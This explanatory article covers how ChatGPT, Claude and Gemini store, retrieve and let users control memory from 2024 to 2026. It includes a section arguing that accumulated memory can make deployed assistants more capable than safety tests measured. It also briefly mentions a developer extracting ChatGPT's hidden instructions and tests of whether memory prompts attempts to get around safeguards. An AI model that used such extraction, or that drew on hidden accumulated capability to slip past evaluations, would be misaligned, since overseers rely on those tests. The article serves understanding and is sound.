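# Memory controls in commercial AI assistants since 2024

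## What memory means in an AI assistant

Memory in an AI assistant is information that the assistant keeps outside a conversation and can use in later ones. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude have all gained it since 2024. With memory on, a user who has explained a job or a half-finished project can continue the next day without explaining it again. The company then also holds a growing record of what the user has told the assistant, so each company has released controls with the feature. Users can switch memory off, delete what it holds, or open a temporary chat (called an incognito chat in Claude), which stays out of their history and future memory. Some of the data also expires automatically.

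Providers offer memory controls mostly as privacy controls, but they may also affect how capable an assistant becomes. An assistant that accumulates notes, files and saved instructions over months can get better at its work, perhaps including work that nobody wants it to be good at. Deleting the notes might remove that improvement. Whether it does depends on where the system stores memory, which is outside the model.

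### Why a model starts each chat from nothing

A language model uses a very large collection of numbers, called weights, to predict what text is likely to follow a given stretch of text. Training sets the weights. Once a provider releases a model, it runs the same weights for every user, and producing a reply does not change them. The model's other input is the context window, which contains the text, and in current products also the images and files, that the model processes for that reply. Apart from some deliberate randomness in word choice, the reply depends only on the weights and the context window.

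Within a single chat, an assistant appears to remember because its software reloads the conversation into the model's context window each time the user sends a message. The model can then use a remark from twenty minutes earlier. If the chat outgrows the window, the software has to drop or condense the early part.

Suppose that on Monday a user tells an assistant that a project's deadline has moved from August to September, and the assistant redraws the schedule. On Tuesday the user opens a new chat and asks how many weeks are left. The context window now holds only the provider's standing instructions and Tuesday's question, and the weights have not changed, so the model cannot access the new date. "Forgetting" is a slightly misleading word for this, since the model never stored the date. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* uses a more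 exact phrase for Claude without memory, "stateless chat interface".

### How a product adds memory

An AI assistant can carry information between conversations by storing some text outside the context window and putting it back in later. In February 2024, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) described a simple, early version of this in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, after getting ChatGPT to print its hidden instructions. According to those instructions, whatever the model sent to a tool named "bio" would "appear in the model set context below in future conversations".

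With such a tool, the model writes both a reply and a one-line note on Monday, such as "Project deadline moved to September", and the software saves the note under the user's account. On Tuesday the software builds the prompt from the standing instructions, the note and the new question. The model processes all of this as one text and counts the weeks to September. Anthropic advertises Claude's memory with nearly the same example in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, where a user mentions that a project deadline has moved to September and "your next conversation already knows".

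Without memory, an assistant's reply depends on the model's weights and the current conversation. With memory, it also depends on text that the software retrieves from storage. The weights are the same in both cases.

A saved memory is a separate item that the assistant stores, either at the user's request or on its own. Products also build derived memory, a summary or set of notes that the system draws from past chats and keeps revising. Some can also search the stored conversations themselves. All this soon comes to more text than it makes sense to load every time, so the system has to select what to use. ChatGPT decides which of the available information is relevant to a reply, according to an OpenAI help page, and Android Authority (2026) described Gemini as bringing up only the most relevant items "instead of stuffing everything into the model". A stored memory can therefore have no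 effect on a particular answer.

A control can act at several points between Monday and Tuesday. It can stop the assistant from writing notes, erase existing notes, or keep them in storage but out of the prompt. A control can do some of these without doing the others. For example, pausing Claude's memory stops it from writing or using notes but doesn't delete any.

### What can outlast a conversation

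As long as the user is talking to the same model, the September deadline from Monday's chat can change Tuesday's answer only if it persists as text that the model can read again. That text could be the saved note, a summary derived from the chat, or a searchable copy of the chat.

A conversation can also survive as a copy that the provider can read but the assistant does not use. Gemini's temporary chats never appear in the user's history or personalize later replies, but Google keeps them for up to 72 hours to answer the user and process feedback, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic keeps incognito chats for at least 30 days for safety purposes, and the owners of the customer's account can export them. A retained copy matters for privacy because someone might read it, but it adds nothing to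 what the assistant can do later unless the software includes it in a prompt.

Lastly, the chat may be used as training data and so alter the weights of a later model. When OpenAI first tested memory, it wrote in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that it might use what people type into ChatGPT, including memories, to improve its models. Users could turn this off, and OpenAI excluded Team and Enterprise customers. The note changes replies for one user, while training changes them very slightly for everyone who uses the new model. One sentence about a deadline will probably leave nothing recoverable in the weights, but deleting the note afterwards does not undo the training.

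A setting can greatly improve privacy without changing what the assistant can do. Suppose an assistant saves a date from Monday's conversation as a note and uses it to answer a question on Tuesday. Opting out of training leaves the note in place, so Tuesday's answer stays the same. Deleting the note changes the answer, unless the model can find the date in another chat. This is true even if a copy of Monday's conversation stays on a server for weeks.

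### How the products changed, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began testing saved memories with a small share of its free and Plus users on 13 February 2024, and announced temporary chats the same day. Android Authority reported at the time that saved memories reached all Plus subscribers outside Europe and Korea on 29 April, which is presumably why OpenAI now gives April 2024 as the launch date. Free, Team and Enterprise users had the feature by 5 September. At this stage ChatGPT mostly saved information when given a strong cue, such as an explicit request to remember a trip. OpenAI's later account, *Dreaming*, compares the experience to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest.

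On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT started to draw on all of a user's past conversations as well, first for Plus and Pro subscribers. Free users got a lighter version, based on recent conversations, from 3 June. The April change relied on a background process that reviews past chats and records information from them. The general term for this is consolidation, though OpenAI calls it "dreaming". From then on, a remark could turn up in a later reply without the user asking ChatGPT to remember it or even noticing that it was worth keeping.

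Gemini followed on 13 August 2025, when Google introduced temporary chats and personalization based on past chats. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025) noted that a similar ability already existed, but only for subscribers and only on request. The new personalization setting was on by default.

Anthropic was more cautious at first. Its announcement *Bringing memory to teams at work*, dated 11 September 2025, introduced memory for Claude's Team and Enterprise plans and incognito chats for all users. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that memory was off unless a user enabled it. On 12 September, Willison's *Claude Memory* (2025), citing Shlok Khemani's reverse engineering, still described Claude as starting every chat without information from earlier ones and searching them only when the user asked. Memory became available to more paying subscribers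 on 23 October, the date of Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025). It reached all users, including free ones, in March 2026, according to a Syracuse University guide. By late August 2026, it was on by default for individual accounts and off by default only for organizations.

All three products changed again in 2026:

- On 14 January Google launched Personal Intelligence in the United States. It lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data if the user connects them, as Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, announced.
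- On 4 June, the date of Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's mixture of saved notes and dreaming with a new system built on dreaming. It added a summary page that users can read and correct.
- On 25 August Claude's chat began to share one memory with Cowork, the Claude product that carries out longer tasks. Claude also started saving topics during a chat, where before it had summarized conversations after they ended, as McNeal (2026), in *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat*, reported.
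- On 10 November Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, described a new page on which Gemini users can see, edit and delete what it remembers, and look up past changes. Google's stated limit was adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge found the page working on a free account abroad.

The visible controls improved over these three years, but the assistants also began collecting far more, without users asking them to. A description of any of these products from 2024, or even from early 2026, is likely to be wrong about what the product stores.

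### Accumulated capability and the inability argument

Memory is one part of what can be called accumulated state, which is everything kept from past use that can affect an assistant's later behaviour. Accumulated state also includes stored chats, files, connected data and skills. Skills are saved instructions, sometimes with code, that an assistant loads to do a certain kind of task. Accumulated capability is the improvement in task performance that comes from accumulated state, with the model unchanged. If P(W, s) is how well a model with weights W and accumulated state s performs on a task, its accumulated capability on that task is P(W, s) minus P(W, nothing).

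Providers promote memory by promising that it makes their assistants more useful over time. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that "the more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes", and Anthropic ended its September announcement by saying that "each conversation with Claude improves the next". In its account of dreaming, OpenAI describes asking ChatGPT, with and without memory, what to buy to use automatic flash metering with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general checklist and left the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it started from the user's camera, housing and two makes of flash, recommended a specific trigger, and warned that probably no single trigger would work with both flashes.

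OpenAI chose that example, so it is weak evidence of the typical size of the effect. Memory can also make answers worse. In another of OpenAI's examples, an assistant with an outdated memory recommends late-night takeaways in Singapore to a user who flew home long ago.

Another reason not to make too much of the camera example is that memory only saved some typing. The user could have got the same answer by entering a list of equipment. Months of work on a hard problem may leave behind something harder to retype, such as a record of which approaches failed or a script that finally runs, and the user might not know which parts of it matter.

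A common argument for the safety of an AI system, called an inability argument, is that the system cannot do a given dangerous thing, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. The evidence is that the model failed at the task, or pieces of it, when testers made a serious effort to get its best performance. The argument also assumes that the system people will use is no more capable than the one tested. Accumulated state casts doubt on that assumption. If the testers ran the model in fresh sessions, they measured P(W, nothing), but a customer half a year later has P(W, s). The test may therefore have understated what the system can do, even though the weights are identical.

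Memory is only text, so it gives a model no power that the right prompt would not also give it. Testers could write helpful notes and put them in the prompt themselves, and a user bent on misuse could paste in the same notes with memory switched off. But testers would have to guess in advance what months of work would turn up, and finding the right text may be most of the difficulty. How much this matters depends on what the memory contains. A tested set of instructions for part of a network attack might help an attacker, while a note that a deadline has moved will not.

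Safety tests of memory do not automatically check whether a model has become better at dangerous tasks since its release. Axios reported in October 2025 that Anthropic had tested whether memory would reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating, or lead to attempts to get around its safeguards. A model could pass all of these tests of its behavior with memory on and still have become much better at a dangerous task.

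Some privacy controls act on s. A reset removes a large part of it by permanently deleting all the memory that a product's reset control covers, and a temporary chat keeps one conversation from adding to it. Other controls, like the training opt-out, leave s unchanged. Together, these controls may limit how much the assistant a person has after months of use differs from the model that testers examined. But most of them work only when the user chooses them, and a user who benefits from the accumulated notes has little reason to reset them.

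## What each assistant stores and how it reaches a reply

A fact from an old chat passes through four steps before it can affect a new reply. Something triggers the assistant to record it, the software stores it in some form, later updates keep or rewrite it, and the software or the model selects it for a new prompt. The effect of a memory control depends on how a product handles each step. If a user says on Monday that a deadline has moved to September, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may each store the remark in a different place, and the older version of Claude's memory might not include it by Tuesday morning.

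Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Mistral's Le Chat and Perplexity have memory features too, and the same four steps apply to them.

### ChatGPT's list of saved memories

ChatGPT's first memory feature stored a list of separate items. In late October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* called it the legacy experience and explained how to switch back to it on accounts that have the option.

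ChatGPT adds an item to the list when the user asks it to remember something, or when it saves a detail on its own as useful context. It stores the item separately from the chat it came from. Items tend to go stale because nothing rewrites them as time passes. For example, a note about a trip to Singapore in July reads the same in September.

OpenAI has described the early list as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. However, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) found that the system had created 96% of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users without being asked. Of all the entries, 28% contained personal data as defined by the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user.

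People who share their memories with researchers may not be typical, but that seems unlikely to explain such a lopsided figure. The two accounts are compatible if an ordinary remark can count as a cue. For example, someone who mentions being vegetarian while asking for a recipe has given ChatGPT a strong cue without meaning to store anything.

Dash also found that 84% of the entries had a direct basis in what the user had told ChatGPT, and took this as a sign that memory represents conversations faithfully. The other 16% may still be correct, but users might be surprised to find them there. The paper proposes a tool, Attribution Shield, that would act before a memory is saved. It would predict which sensitive memories a message is likely to produce, warn the user, and suggest another wording.

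### ChatGPT's background synthesis

Dreaming, the system that OpenAI released in June 2026, needs no such cue. It builds a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel, whereas the old system kept bullet points, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference through chat history.

The biggest change is that ChatGPT now revises its memories. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. ChatGPT can then go back to recommending restaurants near the user's home. The same process can change or drop a detail the user wanted to keep, because the system selects what is most useful to remember.

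One Pro subscriber complained about this on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *Dreaming V3 Sacrifices Real Personalization for Compute Savings*. The subscriber had used saved memories as a notebook, with every entry visible and editable, and objected that the new system chose what was important and often chose badly. A single complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but the tradeoff is real, because a user who wants a list that never changes by itself has to update it by hand.

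When the user asks a question, ChatGPT looks for stored context only if it is likely to improve the answer. Besides saved memories and past chats, it can draw on:

- custom instructions, which are standing directions that the user has written
- files in the user's Library
- content from connected apps, such as Gmail

The exact set depends on the plan and region. ChatGPT could learn about the September deadline from an email that the user never mentioned in a chat. OpenAI also says that memory can shape web searches, for instance by adding a location or diet to a restaurant search. Memory can therefore affect which pages the model reads as well as how it uses them.

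### How OpenAI measured ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI evaluated memory for Plus and Pro accounts on how well it carried useful context forward, followed preferences and constraints, and stayed current over time.

For the first aim, testers can write prompts like the question about underwater camera equipment, which ChatGPT can answer well only if it recalls facts about the user. An answer scores if it uses those facts correctly. For the second, a vegetarian might ask for meal ideas, and testers check whether the suggestions are vegetarian. OpenAI's definition of preferences includes instructions about replies ("don't bring up Stan again") and facts with implications, such as living near San Francisco. For the third, the right answer depends on how much time has passed.

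OpenAI published the results as charts in June 2026:

| Aim | Saved memories, 2024 | Saved memories with the first dreaming system, 2025 | New dreaming system, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The Decoder reported seven of these nine figures, and the other two come from weaker sources. Chaudhary's *How OpenAI's Dreaming V3 Rewires ChatGPT's Memory from the Ground Up* gives the 55.3% for preferences, apparently for the 2025 system. AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* gives the 9.4% for staying current. Both agree with The Decoder on recall. The 9.4% is the least certain number in the table because AI Tool Briefing also wrote, incorrectly, that OpenAI had published no 2025 score for staying current.

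Each update removed nearly half of the remaining recall failures, which fell from 58.5% of the tests to 32.1% and then to 17.2% in the current system. That system also fails about 29% of the preference tests and about 25% of the tests of staying current.

A failure can come from any of several places. ChatGPT may never have written the fact down, a revision may have dropped it, the software may not have selected it, or the model may have had it in the prompt and ignored it. The chance of a right answer is the product of the chances of success at each point:

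P(right answer) = P(written) × P(kept) × P(selected) × P(applied)

Each of these probabilities applies only if the earlier steps succeeded. If all four were equal, each would be about 95% for the 2026 recall score and about 80% for the 2024 score. Recall could therefore double without any one part of the system becoming twice as good. Some of the rise may also come from better language models, if OpenAI ran each memory system with the model in use at the time.

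Stored information improves an assistant's work only if it reaches the prompt. ChatGPT now finds and uses more of the text in a user's chats from 2024, so it can become more useful to that user even if they have added nothing. More people are getting this improvement because OpenAI cut the computing needed to serve dreaming to free users to about a fifth of what it was and raised memory capacity for Plus and Pro subscribers.

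### Claude's synthesis and its topic files

In the older version of its memory, Claude summarizes the user's chats outside projects and combines the main points into a single synthesis, which it updates every 24 hours. Every new standalone chat gets this synthesis as context. Anthropic says a small number of Team and Enterprise organizations still had this version in late November 2026.

The synthesis can lack recent information because it updates on a schedule. If the update runs at noon and the user mentions the new deadline at two o'clock on Monday, a chat on Tuesday morning would start from a synthesis that doesn't include the deadline.

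The newer memory closes that gap by saving information during the chat. Claude does this on its own or when the user tells it to "remember this", and keeps each topic in a short file. The files cover subjects such as the user's job, colleagues, current projects and preferred style, and leave out some sensitive subjects by default. Users can revise a topic by editing the file or telling Claude what to change, and the new version applies from the next conversation. In Anthropic's example, a company has changed its name, and correcting one file corrects the name in every later chat. Anthropic has said much less about how the software selects topics for a particular prompt.

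Claude also uses these topics outside chat. A user who has discussed a conference agenda with Claude could ask Cowork to prepare the budget, and Cowork would already have the headcount, the city and the speakers. Cowork uses memory only when it runs in the cloud, not on the user's own computer. Claude Duet, which Anthropic offers to some paying subscribers as a research preview, reads and adds to the same memory.

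Claude's memory defaults changed again in the autumn of 2026. Memory was already on by default for individual plans. It is now also on by default for each member of most organizations created on or after 31 October, unless that person previously turned it off with the same account. In older organizations, it stays off until a member turns it on. Memory is also not on by default in Claude for Teachers, on Claude's government platforms, or in organizations that have set Claude up for HIPAA, the US law on health data.

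### How Claude searches past chats

Claude can also search the original conversations using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, software searches a collection of text and adds only the best matches to the model's prompt before the model writes its answer, so most of the collection never enters the context window.

One common way to find matches is dense retrieval. A separate model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software converts the search query too, and scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

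score(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the query's vector and d is the passage's. A score near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction. A search for "when is the project due" can then return "deadline moved to September", even though the two phrases share no important words. Other retrieval systems look for matching words, or combine both methods. Anthropic says Claude uses RAG but doesn't specify which kind.

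When the user asks something like "What did we discuss about the schedule?", Claude runs a search, which appears in the chat as a tool call. The reply includes citations that link to the old conversations. Anthropic offers this search on paid plans and turns it on by default. Its setting is separate from the one for memory.

A topic file contains Claude's summary of a fact, while a search can retrieve the original wording. This difference matters most for details that seemed too minor to save. If a user worked with Claude on fixing a script, the topic file might record only that the user is working on it, but a search could recover the error message and the three fixes that failed. If the search misses that passage, or Claude never runs one, those details remain stored but don't affect the reply.

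### Gemini's instructions and insights

Gemini has two kinds of memory, instructions that the user writes and information that Google's software derives from chats. Users can add instructions, still called saved info in some regions, in the settings or by asking Gemini during a chat to remember something. An older Google help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, gives examples such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car". An instruction stays until the user deletes it.

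For derived memory, Gemini refers to the user's stored chats and generates what Google calls "personalized insights." Google (2026) warned in the 26 October 2026 version of its Gemini privacy hub that Gemini may use sensitive information from those chats when this feature is on. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists both "chat summaries" and "personalized insights" among the content that Gemini generates and Google collects. A remark about a deadline could therefore exist in a chat, in a summary, and as an insight about the user's work.

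Google turned this personalization on by default at launch. For users covered by EU or UK data protection law, Google cites consent as its legal basis for Memory and a few other features, such as voice recognition.

Gemini now uses the same information in spoken conversations. The older help page said that saved info did not work in Gemini Live, the voice mode. 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Live could use memories of past chats and information from some connected apps.

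Users can also import memory from a competing assistant. Google's *Make the switch* describes a prompt that the user pastes into another assistant, which writes a summary of the user's preferences. The user copies the summary into Gemini, which analyzes and saves it. Anthropic has an experimental import feature for Claude, and lets users export Claude's memory as a backup or to move it elsewhere. Part of an assistant's memory can therefore remain in a competing product or a text file even after the user changes or deletes the original.

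### How Personal Intelligence selects from Google apps

Personal Intelligence gives Gemini access to material the user may never have discussed with it. Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, described waiting in line at a tire shop without knowing his family minivan's tire size or license plate number. By his account, Gemini suggested tires based partly on road trips in Google Photos, read the plate number from a picture, and found the van's trim level by searching Gmail. No assistant had to save a memory beforehand because the information was already in his photos and emails.

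Gemini 3, the model behind the launch, has a context window of one million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Venkatachary (2026) writes in *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google paper, that a user's emails and photos often exceed this limit by orders of magnitude. If they are a hundred times larger than the window, at least 99% of the material has to be left out of any one prompt.

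Google uses "context packing", its term for finding the relevant pieces of personal data and synthesizing them into the model's working memory. In the paper's example, a user asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip. Gemini searches recent emails for the trip and looks for past restaurant reservations to learn what the user likes. It may also draw on photos, earlier Gemini chats, Search queries and YouTube history. The model runs these searches through tool calls, and the search engine behind them builds on Google's work on dense retrieval. For general questions, the system can skip the personal data and answer faster.

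Gemini can draw the wrong conclusion even when the right email is in the prompt. Venkatachary's example is that it might infer from a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user loves heavy metal, when the tickets were a present for a brother. Gemini can also rely too heavily on something true. For example, it might plan a whole trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them.

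Corrections can fail as well. A user might tell Gemini "I don't usually eat steak" and still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

Google warned in October 2026 that changes in a connected app may take days to affect Gemini. The delay suggests that Gemini relies partly on material it prepared earlier and does not reread every app for each question. When Personal Intelligence launched in January, app connections were off by default, and users chose which apps to include.

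### What users can inspect

Claude's topic list is the easiest to interpret because the user can open the stored files. Anthropic says that everything Claude remembers appears there. However, Claude can also search past chats, which are separate from the list, so it can still find a fact that doesn't appear in any topic.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's memory summary can leave out minor details, details that do not suit a summary, and anything drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not list individually. Users can confirm from the summary that ChatGPT has stored something, but a detail missing from it may still be stored. ChatGPT can also show a Sources list below a reply, with the past chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to it, but this list "may not show every factor that shaped a response".

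ChatGPT may still have access to information that it doesn't mention. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact, but it does not delete the original chat or file.

Gemini's Memory summary groups what it shows into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. It works only in English and only when Memory and stored activity are turned on. Google's privacy hub already mentioned the feature on 26 October, about two weeks before Keverenge described the rollout. *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* (Campbell, 2026) presents editing the summary as a way to shape Gemini's responses.

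In a small test, Ellis (2026, *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*) told Gemini in Afrikaans about having two cats, and the fact appeared in English in the summary. After Ellis asked Gemini to remove it, Gemini could no longer say how many cats Ellis had, though it still remembered that Ellis had changed something about cats. The edit evidently affected replies as well as the summary page.

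The summary page may not show everything Gemini knows about a user, though Ellis recommended it for checking exactly that, including information from connected apps. Google warned in a January paper that Gemini might not show all of a user's personal information on request, because it may not have retrieved everything relevant. The paper predates the summary page, but the page also draws on large collections of chats and app data. Asking Gemini directly is even less reliable. Ellis found the answers inconsistent and often incomplete.

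Gemini's references to its sources can also be missing or wrong. Woodward promised only that Gemini "will try" to point to the connected data it used, and told users to ask if it didn't. According to Google's older help page, the label "Your saved info" could appear under a reply by mistake.

These pages help a user find a wrong address or an embarrassing detail, but they would be a poor guide to what an assistant has become able to do. The text that helps most with a long technical project, such as a record of failed approaches, may be in an old chat or a file and never appear under a heading like hobbies or travel.

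| Assistant and date | What persists | Defaults | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, late October 2026, from OpenAI | A continually updated summary or a list of saved memories; past chats; custom instructions; Library files and connected apps on some plans | Settings vary by plan, region and workspace; the newer memory is off in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated Enterprise workspaces | The summary or list, and Sources under some replies; the summary and Sources may both be incomplete |
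| Claude, 23 November 2026, from Anthropic | Topic files, project memory and past chats | Memory is on for individual plans and in most organizations created since 31 October 2026, and off in older organizations until a member turns it on; chat search is on for paid plans | Every topic file, and links to the past chats that a search used |
| Gemini, August 2025 to November 2026, from Google, Woodward and Keverenge | Instructions, past chats, and the summaries and insights that Gemini derives from them; data in connected apps | Personalization from past chats was on at launch in August 2025; connected apps were off at launch in January 2026 | Instructions; a Memory summary with a history of changes, officially for adult US subscribers; references to connected data in some replies |

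## Temporary chats, off switches and project limits

During a chat, an assistant can read memories it has already stored and save new ones for later chats. Every control that keeps memory out of a conversation blocks reading, saving or both. The names of the controls don't reliably show which, because "temporary", "off" and "paused" mean different things in different products.

A chat may change the accumulated state from s to a new value, s′. If a control blocks reading, the assistant answers in the current chat as though the blocked part of s were empty. If it blocks writing, s′ stays equal to s, so the chat doesn't affect later ones.

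Users need to stop the assistant from reading its memory if they want advice unaffected by last month's chats, and from writing to it if they don't want today's question to come up next month.

### ChatGPT's temporary chats

OpenAI originally said, in February 2024, that ChatGPT's temporary chats would not use memory, appear in the user's history or train its models. An early help page, *Temporary Chats on the ChatGPT macOS app*, said these chats started with "a blank slate", though ChatGPT still followed any custom instructions the user had written.

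On 27 August 2026, OpenAI began giving users a choice between two kinds of temporary chat, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. In a Personalized temporary chat, ChatGPT can use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, which connect it to other apps, while in an Unpersonalized one it uses none of these. ChatGPT doesn't create or update memories in either kind while the chat stays temporary. Users have to choose before they send the first message and can't switch afterwards. With either choice, OpenAI may still use limited context from earlier chats for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

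With the personalized version of temporary chat, someone planning a surprise party could let ChatGPT draw on what it knows about the guests' diets without the party coming up in a later chat. But this version only stops ChatGPT from adding to its memory, so during the chat ChatGPT can still do everything its memory makes possible.

OpenAI's descriptions of the default differ by date. In August, its release notes gave the unpersonalized version as the default. Notebookcheck's news article *ChatGPT* reported the same default from a check on 29 August. The check also found the menu on a free account in Germany, although OpenAI had named only paid plans. By early December, OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* stated that personalization was on by default and that ChatGPT remembers the user's choice for each account or workspace.

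OpenAI seems to have reversed the default within about three months. Because ChatGPT also saves past choices, two people who open a temporary chat on the same day may get different kinds. Anyone who learned in 2024 that temporary chats don't use memory may need to check the menu before typing.

Users can also save a temporary chat, which turns it into a regular one. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that the chat then follows the account's settings for personalization and model training. If memory is on, ChatGPT can use the chat in later replies, and files the user uploaded may be added to their stored files. This applies even to a chat that started without personalization, so ChatGPT can then write to memory from a conversation in which it could not read memory, which no single setting allows.

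Locked chats, which OpenAI introduced on 20 October 2026, work much like personalized temporary chats, except that they stay in the account. ChatGPT hides them from the regular history and from search until the user enters a PIN or unlocks them with the device. OpenAI says ChatGPT can use regular memory in a locked chat, but messages sent while it is locked don't personalize other chats. Locking a chat doesn't remove what ChatGPT already remembered from it. If the user unlocks it permanently, ChatGPT may use the whole conversation for memory.

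Saving or unlocking takes one click and can add what the user typed in private to memory weeks later, including remarks they have forgotten making.

### Claude's incognito chats

According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, Claude neither uses nor adds to its existing memory in an incognito chat, and it can't find the chat later when it searches past conversations. Users can't convert an incognito chat to a regular one or reopen it after closing it, so they have to copy out anything they want to keep.

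In an incognito chat, Claude still has access to the user's profile information, including personal preferences and custom styles. For example, a user whose preferences include "I'm a nurse, so use clinical terms" will still get clinical terms. ChatGPT's Unpersonalized option is stricter because it also drops custom instructions. Anthropic doesn't specify whether Claude can search older chats from an incognito one.

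In the version of the app that Anthropic calls the new Claude experience, incognito chats open in the previous chat experience, where Claude can't create files or run code. Users also can't start an incognito chat inside a project.

The missing tools matter to anyone who uses incognito chats to see what memory adds. Suppose a user asks Claude to fix a data-cleaning script, first in a regular chat and then in an incognito one. In the regular chat, Claude has notes about the project and can run the script to see whether the fix works. In the incognito chat it has neither. If T stands for the full set of tools and T₀ for the reduced set, the comparison measures

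P(W, s, T) − P(W, s₀, T₀)

where P again stands for performance with weights W, and s₀ is the little that remains of the accumulated state, such as the profile preferences. Some of the difference comes from memory and some from the ability to run code, and the user can't tell how much comes from each. ChatGPT's Unpersonalized option has a similar problem because it removes plugins along with memory.

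Claude has a better control for that comparison. Before sending the first message, a user can turn off "Memory" in the "+" menu for that chat alone, or for a single task in Cowork. Claude then doesn't use memory, search past chats or save anything to memory, but the chat is otherwise regular and should have the usual tools. In a project, the switch blocks the project's memory as well as the account's. As with ChatGPT's temporary chats, the user can't change the setting once the conversation has started.

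This switch gives less privacy than an incognito chat. The conversation stays in the user's history, and Anthropic says Claude can still find it when searching from other chats. A user might discuss a job offer with memory off in March, then ask Claude in May, with memory on, to find that conversation. Claude could bring the details into the new chat and save them as a topic there, because the March setting only stopped Claude from writing to memory from the March chat.

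### Gemini's temporary chats

Gemini temporary chats don't appear in Gemini Apps Activity, Google's record of the user's activity in Gemini, and Google doesn't use them for later personalization. When Google launched the feature, it promised not to train its AI models on these chats. It suggested them for private questions and for brainstorming outside the user's usual style.

Gemini's temporary chats limit what it saves, but Google's launch post doesn't promise that Gemini won't use information it already has about the user. 9to5Google (2025) compared the feature to opening Google Search in an incognito window, which might lead people to expect a fresh start. Someone who needs an answer unaffected by past chats would be safer turning off Gemini's Memory setting as well.

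In a temporary chat, Gemini uses the last 24 hours of the conversation as context for its replies, while Google keeps the chat for 72 hours, according to the August 2026 version of Google's privacy hub. If a user mentions a deadline in a temporary chat at nine on Monday morning, Gemini can still use it when the user returns at eight on Tuesday morning. By ten, Gemini can no longer use that message, although Google keeps a copy until Thursday morning.

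### One request in four kinds of chat

Sending the same request in each kind of chat shows the differences most clearly. Suppose ChatGPT and Claude have both stored that a user's project deadline has moved to September, and both accounts have a standing instruction to answer in short bullet points. In August the user writes: "Plan the rest of the project. The client now wants a second prototype." We can then check whether the assistant can read the stored deadline and whether it saves the request for a second prototype.

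In a regular chat with memory on, ChatGPT can plan backwards from September in bullet points. It may also remember the second prototype and could then account for it in a chat about the budget next week.

In a Personalized temporary chat, the plan should be about the same because ChatGPT can use the deadline and the instruction. Next week's chat about the budget won't account for a second prototype unless the user mentions it again.

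In an Unpersonalized temporary chat, ChatGPT has no deadline to work from, so it has to ask for one, guess, or write a plan without dates. It also might not use bullet points, and it can't get the project calendar from a connected app.

In an incognito chat, Claude also has no access to the deadline, but it can still follow the preference for bullet points. If the user then asks for the plan as a spreadsheet, Claude can't create the file in incognito mode in the new experience.

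The user can make up for most of this by typing "the deadline is in September", and all four plans should then be about equally good. That works because the memory was one short fact, but months of notes would be much harder to replace by hand.

If the user likes the plan from the Unpersonalized chat and saves it, the second prototype becomes available to ChatGPT's memory. Claude's incognito chat has no save option, so the user would have to paste the plan into a regular chat.

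### Switches for the whole account

Temporary chats require the user to think about memory each time. An account switch applies until the user changes it back, but the three companies differ in how they treat conversations held while memory was off.

When turning memory off, a Claude user can either pause it, which keeps the stored notes, or reset it, which deletes them all, including those in projects. Claude reads no memory in either case, so it performs the same until the user turns memory back on. It can then use the old notes again if memory was paused, but has none if it was reset.

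When a user pauses memory, Anthropic doesn't later add the conversations held during the pause. Chat search has a separate switch, so a user who pauses memory but leaves search on can still ask Claude to find past conversations. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) advised reviewing both settings to reduce what Claude can access. It also noted that users couldn't keep memory on in chat while blocking it in Cowork. In late November, the closest options were to turn memory off for individual Cowork tasks or to run Cowork on the user's own computer, where it doesn't use memory.

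OpenAI says that if a ChatGPT user turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats that are still in the history. If someone turns memory off in June, discusses a divorce over the summer, and turns memory back on in September, ChatGPT could then remember the divorce. If the user had paused Claude's memory for the same months, Claude would not add those conversations to memory, though it might find them with chat search. A ChatGPT user who wants to keep those chats out of memory permanently would have to use temporary chats and never save them, or delete the chats before turning memory back on.

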